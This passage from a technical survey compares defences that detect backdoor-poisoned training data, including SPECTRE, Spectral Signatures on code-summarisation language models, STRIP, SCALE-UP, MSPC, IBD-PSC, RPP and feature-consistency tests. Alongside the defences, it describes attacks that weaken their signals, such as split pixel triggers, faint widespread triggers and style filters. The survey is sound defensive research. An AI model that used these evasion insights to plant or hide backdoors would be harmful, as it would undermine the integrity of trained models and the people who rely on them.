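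An attacker can also deliberately weaken the signal. Hayase and colleagues divided the poisoned images into two or three groups, gave each group a different trigger pixel, and put all the pixels on the same image during testing. Each group shifts the features in its own direction, so no single direction carries the full signal. With 500 poisoned images and three pixels, the combined trigger had a 99.0% attack success rate, and Spectral Signatures removed only 147 of the poisoned images.

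### Robust whitening

SPECTRE rescales the features so that clean samples vary equally in every direction. This is called whitening. If μ̂ and Σ̂ are estimates of the clean mean and covariance, each feature vector h becomes

h̃ = Σ̂^(−1/2)(h − μ̂).

In the example, whitening divides axis A by 10 and axis B by 0.5. The variance along A becomes 1 and the variance along B becomes 0.74/0.25, or about 3. Axis B now has the larger variance, and the poisoned samples lie ten units from the clean ones along it.

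But the defender doesn't know which samples are clean, and ordinary whitening uses the covariance of all the samples, including the poisoned ones. In the example, it divides axis B by the square root of 0.74, so both axes end up with a variance of exactly 1. In any number of dimensions, whitening data with its own covariance gives every direction a variance of 1, which removes the extra variance that the poison created. *Towards a Defense Against Backdoor Attacks in Continual Federated Learning* (Wang, Hayase and colleagues, 2022) notes that the direction of greatest variance is then effectively random.

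SPECTRE therefore uses a robust estimator, designed to recover the mean and covariance of the clean samples from a contaminated set. The estimator assumes that clean features roughly follow a Gaussian distribution. It finds the quadratic function of the features whose variance most exceeds what a Gaussian would allow. If the excess is too large, it discards the samples with the most extreme values of that function and repeats the check. Once the excess is small enough, it uses the covariance of the remaining samples as its estimate. This step doesn't require the mean because it uses differences between pairs of samples, which have a mean of zero. A similar procedure then estimates the mean.

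Hayase and colleagues measured how much the robust estimate contributes. The table gives the number of poisoned images SPECTRE removed with no whitening, with ordinary whitening and with robust whitening.

| Trigger | Poisoned images | No whitening | Ordinary whitening | Robust whitening |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One pixel | 500 | 471 | 471 | 500 |
| One pixel | 125 | 0 | 51 | 124 |
| One periodic pattern | 250 | 2 | 105 | 248 |
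| Two periodic patterns | 125 | 0 | 0 | 124 |

Ordinary whitening removes the extra variance but still catches many poisoned images in some attacks. This is probably because the poisoned samples remain far from the clean ones, and SPECTRE's score takes distance into account. In the two-axis example, the two groups are still nearly six units apart after whitening.

### The QUE score

After whitening, the defender could project the samples onto the direction of greatest variance, as Spectral Signatures does, or measure each sample's overall distance from the centre. Hayase and colleagues found that either choice can fail. In a three-pixel attack with 62 poisoned images, projection left five in the training data and distance left 22. In a one-pixel attack with 500 poisoned images, projection left 118 and distance left three. The poisoned features in the one-pixel attack varied along many directions,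 and the direction of greatest variance was 36° away from the one that separated them from the clean features.

SPECTRE uses a compromise called the quantum entropy score, or QUE score:

τ = h̃ᵀQh̃ / Tr(Q), where Q = exp(α(Σ̃ − I)/(‖Σ̃‖ − 1)).

Here Σ̃ is the covariance of all the whitened features, ‖Σ̃‖ is its largest variance in any direction, and Tr(Q) is the sum of the weights Q gives to the different directions. The score is a weighted average of squared distances along those directions, with more weight on directions of higher variance. At α = 0 all directions count equally, and as α approaches infinity only the direction of highest variance counts. Hayase and colleagues use α = 4, which gives the top direction e⁴, or about 55, times the weight of a direction with variance 1. With this setting, SPECTRE left no poisoned images in the one-pixel attack and five in the three-pixel attack.

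### How many dimensions to keep

The number of samples needed for robust estimation grows with d²/ε², where d is the number of dimensions. The features in these experiments had 4,096 dimensions, so d² alone is about 17 million, but each class had only about 5,000 images. SPECTRE therefore first projects the features onto their top k singular vectors.

No fixed k works for every attack. If k is too small, the projection can discard the direction that contains the poison. If it is too large, the projection includes directions in which the clean features are far from Gaussian, which distort the estimate. k had to be at least 85 in a two-pixel attack with 31 images, but at most 55 in a clean-label attack with 500 images.

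SPECTRE chooses k by trying several values. For each one, it removes the suspected samples, whitens the whole class with the covariance of the samples that remain, and calculates the average QUE score. It keeps the k that gives the highest average. The reasoning is that if the removed samples were the poisoned ones, the remaining covariance describes clean data, and the poisoned samples stand out strongly against it.

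Choosing k automatically works almost as well as choosing it with hindsight. Across the attacks, it removed an average of 98.2% of the poisoned images and at least 87.1% in every attack. The best k would have removed 98.6% on average and at least 90.3%. A fixed k of 20 removed 76.5% on average but missed all the poisoned images in at least one attack.

### SPECTRE against Spectral Signatures

The table compares the two methods on CIFAR-10, with trucks labelled as deer. Each method removed 1.5 times the true number of poisoned images.

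| Trigger | Poisoned images | Attack success rate before | Removed by Spectral Signatures | Attack success rate after Spectral Signatures | Removed by SPECTRE | Attack success rate after SPECTRE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One pixel | 500 | 94.2% | 471 | 0.4% | 500 | 0.0% |
| One pixel | 250 | 89.0% | 103 | 88.0% | 249 | 0.1% |
| One pixel | 125 | 62.7% | 0 | 83.4% | 122 | 0.0% |
| Three pixels | 500 | 99.0% | 147 | 97.0% | 486 | 0.0% |
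| Periodic pattern | 500 | 97.5% | 19 | 97.6% | 493 | 0.4% |
| Periodic pattern | 125 | 91.2% | 0 | 91.6% | 123 | 0.0% |

In the third row, the attack became more successful after Spectral Signatures cleaned the data. Hayase and colleagues attribute this to the removal of clean images. But removing 187 clean images would have raised the poisoned share of the class only from 2.4% to 2.5%. Each result comes from a single trained model, so random variation between training runs is a more likely cause.

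Activation Clustering did badly in the same tests, even though Hayase and colleagues specified which of its two clusters contained more poison. In the one-pixel attack, it removed 375 of the poisoned images when there were 500 and 11 when there were 125.

Neither spectral method needs poisoned samples to have wrong labels, so both can also find clean-label poison. In one attack, Hayase and colleagues used perturbed images of deer with a trigger in each corner. Both methods removed all the poisoned images when there were 250. With 125, the attack success rate was 84.3%, and Spectral Signatures removed one poisoned image while SPECTRE removed all 125.

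SPECTRE did less well on some of the nine other pairs of classes that Hayase and colleagues tried. With three pixels and 125 poisoned images, it removed at most one poisoned image for three of the pairs. For dogs labelled as cats, the attack success rate rose from 53.3% before the defence to 66.8% after it. Even with 500 poisoned images, SPECTRE missed 126 of the planes labelled as trucks, and the attack still succeeded on 57.6% of test images. Hayase and colleagues suspect that in these cases the network merges clean and poisoned features before the layer that SPECTRE examines. If so, examining a different layer might work better, but the defender would need some way to find it.

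A theorem by Wang and colleagues helps explain SPECTRE's advantage with rare poison. They assume that the clean and poisoned features each follow a Gaussian distribution, and they measure the distance between the means in clean standard deviations. With robust whitening, the distance needed for detection grows roughly like √log(1/ε), where ε is the poisoned share of a class. When ε falls from 5% to 0.1%, this distance grows by about half, while the distance in Tran and colleagues' condition grows sevenfold. The theorem doesn't give the constant, so it doesn't establish which method needs the smaller distance at a particular poisoning rate. It also requires a number of samples that grows at least as fast as 1/ε³, which increases 125,000-fold over the same fall in ε.

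SPECTRE takes more computation than Spectral Signatures because it repeats its robust estimate for every class and many values of k. Beyond the two training runs, Spectral Signatures needs only one singular vector per class. Hayase and colleagues' implementation of SPECTRE avoids storing the largest matrices, which made it several orders of magnitude faster than a direct implementation. Running all the defences in their experiments took about 200 CPU-core hours, while training and retraining the networks took about 100 GPU hours.

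### Class labels, target class and poisoning rate

Both methods need class labels, though not necessarily correct ones, to train the classifier and to group the samples.

Spectral Signatures filters every class, so it doesn't need to know which one the attacker targeted. Filtering every class probably contributes to its low score in the Cognitive Distillation experiments, where the target class is unknown.

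To find the target class, SPECTRE runs its search for the best k on every class and chooses the one with the highest average QUE score. This picked the correct class in every attack with a success rate above 33%. SPECTRE then removes samples from that class alone.

The rule always selects exactly one class, so it would remove samples even from clean data, and it would clean only one class if an attacker targeted several. In Chen and colleagues' attack on MNIST, which planted a backdoor into all ten digits, it would leave nine classes uncleaned.

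Neither method estimates the poisoning rate. SPECTRE uses an assumed number of poisoned samples both to decide how many samples to remove and in its robust estimator, which affects the choice of k and of the target class. Hayase and colleagues supplied the true number in their experiments.

In tests of SPECTRE, removing up to twice as many samples as were poisoned hardly changed the share of poison caught, compared with removing exactly as many as were poisoned. Underestimating the number of poisoned samples is more dangerous. A defender who assumes 250 poisoned images when there are 500 removes 375 from the target class, so at least 125 poisoned ones remain. In the table above, 125 images with a periodic pattern were enough for an attack success rate of 91.2%.

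### Settings for code models

Spectral Signatures has become a common defence for models that process code, usually with settings taken from earlier work. *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection* (Le, Le-Cong and colleagues, 2025) tested whether those settings work well. The tests used models that write short descriptions of Python functions, with a backdoor that made them describe any function containing the trigger as loading safely from disk.

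The attacks used three kinds of trigger, none of which changed what the code did. One inserted the same piece of useless code every time, another generated varied useless code from a grammar, and the third renamed variables in a way that depended on the function. Combining each trigger with a poisoning rate of 1%, 5% or 10% of the whole dataset gave nine attacks, all of which had a success rate of 100% without a defence.

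Le and colleagues varied three settings:

- **Number of singular vectors:** 1, 2, 3, 10, 15, 20 or 50. The original method uses one, while ten is usual for code.
- **Model that supplies the features:** CodeBERT or CodeT5, two language models trained on code.
- **Share of the dataset to remove:** 10% or 15%.

This gave 28 combinations, or 252 experiments across the nine attacks, which took 1,260 hours on A100 GPUs. The paper's pseudocode loops over class labels, but descriptions of functions don't fall into classes, so it is unclear how the method grouped the samples.

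The usual settings were ten singular vectors and the removal of 1.5 times the poisoning rate. Le and colleagues report that these were suboptimal in six of the nine attacks, and that the best settings lowered the attack success rate by an average of 41.67 percentage points in those six. Their detailed results show an improvement in only five. In the sixth, the variable-renaming attack at 5%, the success rate was 0% with either choice. Among the five, the gains varied widely:

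| Trigger | Share of the dataset poisoned | Attack success rate with the usual settings | Attack success rate with the best settings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed code | 5% | 98.25% | 28.07% |
| Fixed code | 10% | 100% | 42.11% |
| Code from a grammar | 5% | 100% | 4.29% |
| Code from a grammar | 10% | 100% | 99.02% |
| Renamed variables | 10% | 38.95% | 13.68% |

A defender should expect smaller gains than these, because Le and colleagues picked the best settings for each attack after measuring the attack success rate of all 28. A defender who doesn't know the trigger can't measure that rate.

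The clearest pattern is that, at a poisoning rate of 1%, the defence worked far better with more singular vectors. The attack success rate after the defence averaged 10.8% with ten or more vectors and 97.8% with three or fewer. This fits the mixture formula, in which rare poison adds little variance and so is unlikely to show up in the first few directions. SPECTRE also needed many dimensions to catch the weakest attacks it was tested on.

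Le and colleagues also conclude that fewer vectors work better at higher poisoning rates, but the evidence for this is weak. At 5% poisoning, the average attack success rate was 75.9% with few vectors and 82.2% with many. At 10%, it was 90.1% and 91.7%. Both differences are smaller than the margins of error. Removing 15% of the data worked better than removing 10%, with average attack success rates of 67.3% and 78.4%. Neither feature model was better against every trigger.

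Retraining a model for every setting takes a lot of compute, so many studies that compare defences report only the true positive rate. Across all the experiments, that rate had a rank correlation of just 0.31 with how well the defence worked. Le and colleagues recommend instead reporting the share of the remaining samples that are clean, which had a correlation of 0.76. Both measures are useful for research, but a defender with an unknown dataset can't calculate them because they require knowing which samples are poisoned.

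For the attacks at 5%, the reported correlations are −0.05 for the true positive rate and 0.57 for the clean share, a puzzlingly large gap. If the poisoning rate and the number of removed samples are fixed, catching more poison always leaves a cleaner dataset, so the two measures must rank the settings identically. Changing the removed share from 10% to 15% should alter the ranking only slightly. Le and colleagues don't explain the difference.

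They also tried the larger number of vectors on a newer model, Qwen2.5-Coder, with 1% of the data poisoned. Using 50 vectors instead of 10 cut the attack success rate from 100% to 50% for code from a grammar and from 25% to 12.5% for renamed variables, but the rate stayed at 100% for fixed code. These round percentages suggest that each test used only a handful of examples.

Choosing the number of vectors this way requires a rough estimate of the poisoning rate. Le and colleagues suggest that a defender could get one by testing the model on data from the same untrusted source. The attacker's fixed description is easy to predict, so heavy poisoning in the test set inflates the model's score. A clean model scored 17.7 on BLEU, a measure of how closely a text matches a reference. Models trained and tested on data with 10% poison scored about 26, well above published results for the task. With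 1% poison, the scores ranged from 17.4 to 19.5, too close to the clean score for a defender to notice the attack. A defender who sees nothing unusual should therefore assume that any poison is rare and use many vectors.

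## STRIP and scaling tests: predictions that stay fixed when the input changes

Activation Clustering and the spectral methods compare a sample with the rest of its class. Another group of detectors tests each sample on its own by changing the image, or in one case the model, and checking whether the prediction changes. Because a trigger has to work on any image the attacker puts it on, a poisoned image should stay in the target class after a change that would alter the prediction for a clean one.

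### Blending with other images

STRIP, which Gao, Xu and colleagues introduced in *STRIP* (2019), changes an image by overlaying other pictures on it:

1. Draw N verified images at random and blend each one with the image under test.
2. Run the N blends through the model to get a set of class probabilities pᵢ for each.
3. Calculate the entropy of each set, −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ. This is 0 if one class gets all the probability and highest if the classes share it equally.
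4. Average the N entropies and flag the image if the average is at or below a threshold.

The table works through an example with invented probabilities for the classes cat, dog and truck, where truck is the target class.

| Blend | Clean image: cat, dog, truck | Entropy | Poisoned image: cat, dog, truck | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50, 0.30, 0.20 | 1.49 | 0.01, 0.01, 0.98 | 0.16 |
| 2 | 0.10, 0.60, 0.30 | 1.30 | 0.02, 0.01, 0.97 | 0.22 |
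| 3 | 0.20, 0.10, 0.70 | 1.16 | 0.00, 0.01, 0.99 | 0.08 |
| Average | | 1.31 | | 0.15 |

A threshold of 0.5 would flag only the poisoned image.

The score measures how unsure the model is about each blend, although Gao and colleagues describe it as a measure of how much the predicted classes vary. If the model gave 98% probability to a different class for each of the three blends, the average entropy would still be about 0.16, and STRIP would flag the image. The score works because the model is usually unsure about a blend of two clean pictures.

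To set the threshold, the defender scores verified images, fits a normal distribution to the scores and picks the point below which, for example, 1% of clean images should fall. This sets the false positive rate without any poisoned examples. The normal approximation fails at very low rates. For one trigger on MNIST, a false positive rate of 0.05% would require a negative threshold, but entropy is never negative.

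Gao and colleagues tested 2,000 clean and 2,000 poisoned inputs at a time, with N = 100. STRIP missed no poisoned images on CIFAR-10 or on GTSRB, a set of German traffic signs, even at a false positive rate of 0.5%. On MNIST, it missed 1.85% of the digits with a nine-pixel square at a false positive rate of 1%, although the paper's text gives a figure below 1%. On CIFAR-10, STRIP made no errors when the trigger was a Hello Kitty picture covering the whole image at 70% transparency.

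STRIP is weaker against triggers that work only on certain classes. In one test, the trigger made the model assign 98.2% of images from seven source classes to the target class, but only 19.7% of ships and 12.4% of trucks. Blending a ship into a triggered image can therefore weaken the backdoor's effect. The entropies of clean and poisoned images still had different distributions, but a defender without poisoned examples wouldn't know where to set the threshold. Gao and colleagues leave this problem to future work.

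### From filtering inputs to cleaning training data

STRIP is meant to filter inputs to a model already in use. It assumes the defender received a finished model and never sees the poisoned training data.

A defender who has the training data can train a model on it and compute the same score for every training sample. The model has already fitted these samples, so its predictions on clean ones may be more confident than they would be on new images. The defender still needs verified images to set the threshold. If the defender instead flags the lowest 1% of scores and 10% of the dataset is poisoned, STRIP can catch at most a tenth of the poisoned samples.

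Pal, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor Secrets Unveiled*, used STRIP to score training sets. On CIFAR-10, with 10% of the whole dataset poisoned, its AUROC was above 98% for five attacks, two of them clean-label, and 89.6% for WaNet, which warps the whole image slightly. For Adaptive-Blend, an attack designed to keep poisoned features close to clean ones, the AUROC was 13.8% at a poisoning rate of 0.3%, which means STRIP usually ranked clean images as more suspicious than poisoned ones.

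STRIP did much worse on new inputs in *IBD-PSC* (Hou, Feng and colleagues, 2024). Its AUROC on CIFAR-10 was 46.9% for WaNet and 45.3% for Blend, an attack that overlays a faint picture on the image. Pal and colleagues, who had measured 99.6% for Blend, trained their models without random crops and flips. Hou and colleagues used both, but neither paper tested whether this explains the gap.

### Multiplying the pixels

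SCALE-UP needs no other pictures. The method, from Guo, Li and colleagues (2023), in *SCALE-UP*, multiplies every pixel value by several factors, such as 3, 5, 7, 9 and 11, and cuts off any result above the maximum brightness. The detection score is called scaled prediction consistency:

SPC(x) = number of factors n for which n·x gets the same predicted class as x ÷ number of factors.

An image that keeps its class at four of the five factors scores 0.8. SCALE-UP flags an image if its score exceeds a threshold. It needs only the predicted class, so it can run on a model that doesn't output probabilities.

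A theorem gives the idea some support. In an idealised model based on kernel regression, a scaled poisoned image keeps the target class as the number of poisoned samples approaches the number of clean ones. Real attacks poison far less than half of the data, so the experiments are better evidence. With 0.4% of CIFAR-10 poisoned, the AUROC was above 95% for test images on which the trigger worked, and above 80% for all images with the trigger.

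A second version of SCALE-UP uses 100 verified images per class to correct for classes whose clean images tend to keep their predictions. This raised the average AUROC on CIFAR-10 only slightly, from 92.8% to 93.3%. STRIP did slightly better than SCALE-UP on the BadNets patch, at 98.9% against 97.1%, but was close to chance on WaNet and on ISSBA, which adds a different invisible pattern to each image. The version of SCALE-UP without verified data reached 91.8% and 94.5% on these two attacks.

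Later tests were less favourable. Hou and colleagues measured an AUROC of 67.2% for WaNet and 64.4% for Blend, and Pal and colleagues got 72.6% and 50.3% on training data. False alarms were also concentrated in the target class. In Hou and colleagues' BadNets test, SCALE-UP flagged 72.7% of the clean images in the target class and 29.0% of those in other classes. Using it to clean that training set would therefore delete most of the target class's clean images.

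### Saturated pixels

Many of these errors come from the limit on brightness. Pixel values run from 0 for black to 1 for white, so multiplying by 11 turns every value above 0.09 into 1. If a white trigger lies on a background with a brightness of 0.3, a factor of 3 raises the background to 0.9, and a factor of 5 makes it as white as the trigger, which disappears. Pal and colleagues found this effect in poisoned images with low scores. In one CIFAR-10 example, the Blend trigger had practically vanished at a factor of 7.

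Dark clean images cause the opposite error. An object with a brightness of 0.05 reaches only 0.55 at a factor of 11, so its shape stays visible and the model still recognises it. Pure black and pure white pixels don't change. The prediction stays the same, so SCALE-UP treats the clean image as poisoned.

### Learning a mask for the trigger

Pal and colleagues try to avoid both errors with a mask that shows the trigger and hides the rest of the image. Their method, MSPC (mask-aware scaled prediction consistency), subtracts a small constant τ from every pixel to delay saturation, multiplies the result by a mask m with values between 0 and 1, and only then scales it:

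ℓ(x) = average over the factors n of φₙ(x),

where φₙ(x) is +1 if n·(x − τ)⊙m gets the same predicted class as x, and −1 if it doesn't. The symbol ⊙ means multiplication pixel by pixel. With a good mask, a poisoned image should keep its class and a clean one should lose it.

The defender knows neither the trigger nor the poisoned samples, so the method searches for both. Let wᵢ be 1 if sample i is flagged and 0 otherwise. MSPC alternates between two problems:

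- **Given the mask, choose the flags** to minimise Σᵢ (1 − wᵢ) ℓ(xᵢ).
- **Given the flags, choose the mask** to minimise (1/N) Σᵢ wᵢ Dᵢ(m) + λ‖m‖₁.

Here N is the number of samples and Dᵢ(m) is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the model's probabilities for the original image and for its masked and scaled version, averaged over the scaling factors. Dᵢ(m) is small when the mask preserves the prediction. The last term penalises large masks.

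Flagging every sample with a positive ℓ solves the first problem. MSPC therefore starts with a mask that shows the whole image, then alternates between flagging these samples and fitting the mask to them by gradient descent.

This procedure needs no verified data. Its threshold is always zero, which amounts to a majority vote, so with the eleven factors from 2 to 12, MSPC flags a sample whose predicted class stays the same at six or more. The defender doesn't have to adjust the threshold for each dataset, but someone still has to choose τ, λ and the factors.

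All samples share one mask. This suits a trigger that always appears in the same place, but a trigger whose position varies would probably require a larger mask, which would also show more of the clean images.

The table gives some of the results on training data. The poisoning rate was 10% of the whole dataset, except for Adaptive-Blend, where it was 0.3%. ImageNet200 is a 200-class subset of ImageNet.

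| Dataset and attack | AUROC, plain scaling | AUROC, MSPC | True positive rate, MSPC | False positive rate, MSPC | Attack success rate after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, BadNets | 83.2% | 95.1% | 100% | 15.6% | 0.5% |
| CIFAR-10, Blend | 50.3% | 95.3% | 99.9% | 10.4% | 3.9% |
| CIFAR-10, WaNet | 72.6% | 93.3% | 87.9% | 11.3% | 32.9% |
| CIFAR-10, Adaptive-Blend | 33.1% | 90.5% | 90.4% | 12.0% | Not given |
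| Tiny ImageNet, Blend | 71.2% | 99.3% | 97.9% | 0.6% | 32.4% |
| ImageNet200, Blend | 63.2% | 98.4% | 93.5% | 0.3% | 89.3% |

MSPC ranks poisoned samples much better than plain scaling does, but in several cases it misses enough of them for the attack to work. On ImageNet200, it removed 93.5% of the Blend images, but the attack still succeeded 89.3% of the time. On CIFAR-10, the bigger problem is false alarms. Removing the flagged images in the BadNets test reduced accuracy on clean images from 88.4% to 81.4%.

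The Adaptive-Blend result is impressive but hard to explain. At the same majority threshold, plain scaling flagged 4.2% of the 150 poisoned images and 18.2% of the clean ones. If MSPC's first round flagged images at similar rates, only about six of the roughly 9,000 flagged images were poisoned, and it is unclear how a mask fitted to that set could isolate the trigger. The final result contains 136 correct detections and about 6,000 false alarms, so only about 2% of the flagged images are poisoned.

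### Scaling the model instead of the image

IBD-PSC, the method of Hou and colleagues, avoids saturation by leaving the image alone and changing the model. Many image classifiers contain batch-normalisation layers, which standardise their input a and then rescale it:

b = γ(a − mean)/(standard deviation) + β.

Training sets the values of γ and β. Unlike pixels, they have no upper limit. IBD-PSC works in three steps:

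1. Multiply γ and β by 1.5 in the last batch-normalisation layer, then in the last two, and so on, until the model misclassifies more than 60% of a verified set of 100 images. Call the number of layers this takes k.
2. Make five versions of the model, with the last k, k + 1, k + 2, k + 3 and k + 4 of these layers scaled.
3. For each sample, average the probabilities that the five versions give to the class the original model predicted. Flag the sample if the average exceeds 0.9.

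The theoretical argument is that, if the features of each class are modelled as a Gaussian distribution, a backdoor gives the target class the widest one. Far from the centre, the widest distribution always has the highest density. Suppose one class has a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 1, and the target class has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 2. A feature value of 3 is almost four times as likely under the first class. If scaling triples the value to 9, it becomes almost a million times as likely under the target class. As scaling increases, the model should therefore start to classify clean images as the target class, as it already does with poisoned ones.

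The argument implies that clean images in the target class should also stay in that class and look poisoned. Hou and colleagues found instead that the scaled models tended to move them into classes that are hard to learn, such as cats, a result they call unexpected. The false positive rate for these images was 0.2% with BadNets but 69.2% with WaNet. The theorem explains at best part of why the method works.

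IBD-PSC still detected backdoor samples well. Its AUROC on test inputs, averaged over seven attacks, was 99.2% on CIFAR-10, 96.9% on GTSRB and 99.0% on a 200-class subset of ImageNet. On models without a backdoor, it flagged 2% to 3% of clean images on CIFAR-10, 6% to 7% on GTSRB and under 0.4% on the ImageNet subset.

Hou and colleagues also used it to clean CIFAR-10 training sets poisoned with the BadNets patch, WaNet or a 16-degree rotation. It found all the poisoned images in each set. The text gives false positive rates close to 0%, but the detailed results show 6.6%, 8.1% and 7.9%. After retraining, the attack success rate was below 1% for all three. In the same comparison, MSPC found only 55.1% of the WaNet images, with a false positive rate of 18.6%.

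The verified images need correct labels, because the first step counts classification errors to choose how many batch-normalisation layers to scale. When Hou and colleagues skipped this step and scaled every batch-normalisation layer, the F1 score fell to 6% for Blend and to zero for a clean-label attack. The method also can't run on networks without batch normalisation, which include many transformers.

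### Adding random noise

RPP (randomized probability perturbation), introduced by Lin, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *RPP*, goes back to changing the input. It adds Gaussian noise to the image and measures how far the class probabilities move. For J noisy copies, the score is

RPP(x) = (1/J) Σⱼ maxₖ |pₖ(x) − pₖ(x + εⱼ)|,

where pₖ is the probability of class k and εⱼ is the noise in copy j. A low score means that the prediction is stable and the sample suspicious. Three copies were enough in the experiments.

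RPP needs verified images to set its threshold, 100 by default. It uses conformal prediction, which derives the threshold from the ranking of the verified images' scores and makes no assumption about the shape of their distribution. With 100 verified images and a target error rate of 5%, the threshold is the sixth-lowest score. If a new clean sample is equally likely to fall anywhere in the ranking, it has a 6/101 chance (about 6%) of scoring at or below this threshold.

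The measured false positive rates were often much higher. With the BadNets trigger, they ranged from 1.2% to 23.9% on SVHN, a dataset of house numbers, and from 2.0% to 31.2% on Tiny ImageNet. The random choice of the 100 verified images adds a standard deviation of only 2.3 percentage points, too little to explain these rates. A more likely cause is that the model was trained on the samples under inspection but not on the verified images. Its predictions are probably more stable on data it has fitted, which pushes the scores of clean training samples below the threshold.

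### What RPP's certificate covers

Lin and colleagues present RPP as the first certified detector of poisoned training samples. Their theorem promises detection if the size of the trigger, ‖δ‖₂, meets the condition

‖δ‖₂ ≥ σ(Φ⁻¹(p − ζ) − Φ⁻¹(q)).

The size is the square root of the sum of squared pixel changes, σ is the standard deviation of the noise, and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. The model gives the target class a probability of p for the image with the trigger. With noise but no trigger, the probability of the target class is at most q. ζ is an upper limit on the RPP score, and Lin and colleagues use the detection threshold as this limit.

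According to the theorem, a large trigger guarantees detection, but the proof gives only a lower bound on the score, p − Φ(Φ⁻¹(q) + ‖δ‖₂/σ). This bound implies the converse, that if RPP detects a sample, the trigger must be large. Guaranteeing detection would require an upper bound on the score.

Suppose that σ = 1, p = 0.99, q = 0.01 and the threshold is 0.5. According to the theorem, RPP detects triggers larger than about 2.3. The proof shows that the score is at least 0.90 for a trigger of size 1, so RPP will miss it. For a trigger of size 3, the proof shows only that the score is at least 0.24, so it could be above or below 0.5. The case for using RPP therefore depends on its measured detection rates.

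### Unequal class sizes

RPP is designed mainly for imbalanced datasets, in which some classes are much larger than others. Such datasets are easier to attack. Lin and colleagues relabelled images from small classes as the largest class, and the same number of poisoned images gave a higher attack success rate as the imbalance grew.

Class imbalance also makes a stable prediction weaker evidence of a backdoor. If one class is 100 times as large as each of nine others, it holds 92% of the data, and a model can be accurate by predicting that class for almost any image. Noise then has little effect on predictions for clean images either. To adjust for this, RPP resamples its verified images to match the class sizes and recalculates the threshold, which was about 0.5 for equal classes and 0.001 when the largest class was 200 times the size of the others.

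Lin and colleagues compared detectors on CIFAR-10 against ten attacks. The table gives averages over the ten attacks when the largest class is 2 or 100 times the size of each other class.

| Detector | True positive rate, 2 times | False positive rate, 2 times | True positive rate, 100 times | False positive rate, 100 times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| STRIP | 51.2% | 20.4% | 24.3% | 21.0% |
| SCALE-UP | 74.4% | 33.3% | 53.4% | 28.8% |
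| MSPC | 76.7% | 28.2% | 30.9% | 9.8% |
| IBD-PSC | 86.9% | 12.7% | 62.7% | 19.2% |
| RPP | 91.2% | 10.8% | 71.3% | 13.2% |

RPP had the highest average detection rate at both levels of imbalance but missed over a quarter of the poisoned samples at the higher one. Its advantage varied by attack. With the 100-fold imbalance, RPP found every BadNets image but only 52.2% of the ISSBA images, fewer than IBD-PSC or SCALE-UP found.

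An attacker can lower these rates further by using a fainter trigger on more images. With 10% of the dataset poisoned and a trigger smaller than 0.8, RPP found 99.7% of the poisoned images when the classes were equal in size, but 46.5% when the largest class was 200 times the size of the others.

### Style filters

DFST is an attack that restyles the whole image instead of adding a patch. In detecting it on CIFAR-10, Pal and colleagues measured an AUROC of 76.8% for STRIP, 57.5% for MSPC and 35.2% for plain scaling. They acknowledge the failure but don't explain it.

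Scaling tests may do poorly on style triggers because a style consists of relations between colours across the picture, and multiplying the pixel values destroys them. An orange pixel with red, green and blue values of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.2 becomes pale yellow at a factor of 3 and pure white at 5. MSPC's mask can't help much, because its penalty favours a small visible region and no small region contains the style. STRIP's blending is gentler, but it mixes the style with the ordinary colours of another picture. The experiments on Cognitive Distillation also include STRIP's scores on style-based triggers. In the comparison by Pal and colleagues, the best detector for DFST, with an AUROC of 88.6%, relies on the opposite finding about features, that transformations change them more in poisoned samples than in clean ones. Neither Hou and colleagues nor Lin and colleagues tested DFST.

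### Passes through the model

The cost of these tests depends mainly on how many times each sample has to go through a model.

| Test | What it changes | Passes per sample | Verified data |
|---|---|---|---|
| STRIP | Blends in other images | 100 in most of the original tests, 10 in one | For the overlays and the threshold |
| SCALE-UP | Multiplies the pixels | 6 with five factors | Optional, 100 images per class |
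| MSPC | Masks and multiplies the pixels | 12 with eleven factors, plus fitting the mask | None |
| IBD-PSC | Multiplies batch-normalisation parameters | 6 | 100 images with correct labels |
| RPP | Adds noise to the pixels | 4 with three noisy copies | 100 images |

For the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10, STRIP with 100 blends needs 5 million passes and RPP needs 200,000. MSPC needs more compute than its 12 passes per image, because each step of fitting the mask also takes a forward and a backward pass for each flagged sample at each factor.

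The published timings understate the computation needed to clean a dataset with these tests. Guo and colleagues report that SCALE-UP slows a model down by only about 5%, but they process all the scaled copies of an image in parallel, which shortens the wait for a single prediction without reducing the total computation. Even so, training usually takes more computation than the tests. Lin and colleagues trained their CIFAR-10 models for 100 epochs, which takes 100 forward and 100 backward passes per image, more than any of the tests needs except possibly MSPC.

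## Feature consistency: poisoned samples that move more under transformation

*Effective Backdoor Defense by Exploiting Sensitivity of Poisoned Samples* (Chen, Wu and Wang, 2022) found that rotating a poisoned image usually changes its deep features more than rotating a clean one does. The paper turns this difference into a detection score called feature consistency towards transformations (FCT). STRIP and SCALE-UP seem to rely on the opposite behavior, since they flag a sample when its prediction stays the same after the image is altered. Both findings can be right, mainly because the tests alter the image in different ways.

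### Measuring the movement

The score is the squared distance between a sample's deep features before and after a transformation τ:

Δ(x) = ‖h(x) − h(τ(x))‖².

Despite the name, a high score means the features are inconsistent, which makes the sample suspicious. In the main experiments, τ rotates the image by a random angle of less than 180° and then shifts it horizontally and vertically. The features come from the layer just before the classifier.

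The defender calculates the score early in training:

1. Train a network on the untrusted data for two epochs, without random crops, flips or other augmentation. By then, the network already puts over 90% of the poisoned training images in the target class.
2. Fine-tune it for ten epochs with a loss that pushes the average features of different classes apart.
3. Run every training image through the network twice, once as it is and once transformed.

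Chen, Wu and Wang attribute the difference in scores to where the features move. Poisoned images of cats, ships and trucks form a single cluster because the trigger dominates their features. Rotation damages the trigger, so the features of a poisoned cat image move to the region where the network places cats. A clean cat image starts in that region and its features move less. Their plots of the feature space show this pattern.

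In a clean-label attack, poisoned images move a much shorter distance, because a poisoned bird labelled "bird" moves from the poisoned cluster to the cluster of clean birds right beside it. After step 1, the squared distance between the two centres was only 0.25, and the scores of clean and poisoned images overlapped. Step 2 raised the squared distance to 4.96, and the scores separated. They also separated when the researchers used their knowledge of which images were poisoned to push that cluster away directly, to a squared distance of 17.19. These experiments are good evidence that distance matters, although it is unclear why pushing different classes apart also separates clean and poisoned images within one class.

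### Three groups of fixed size

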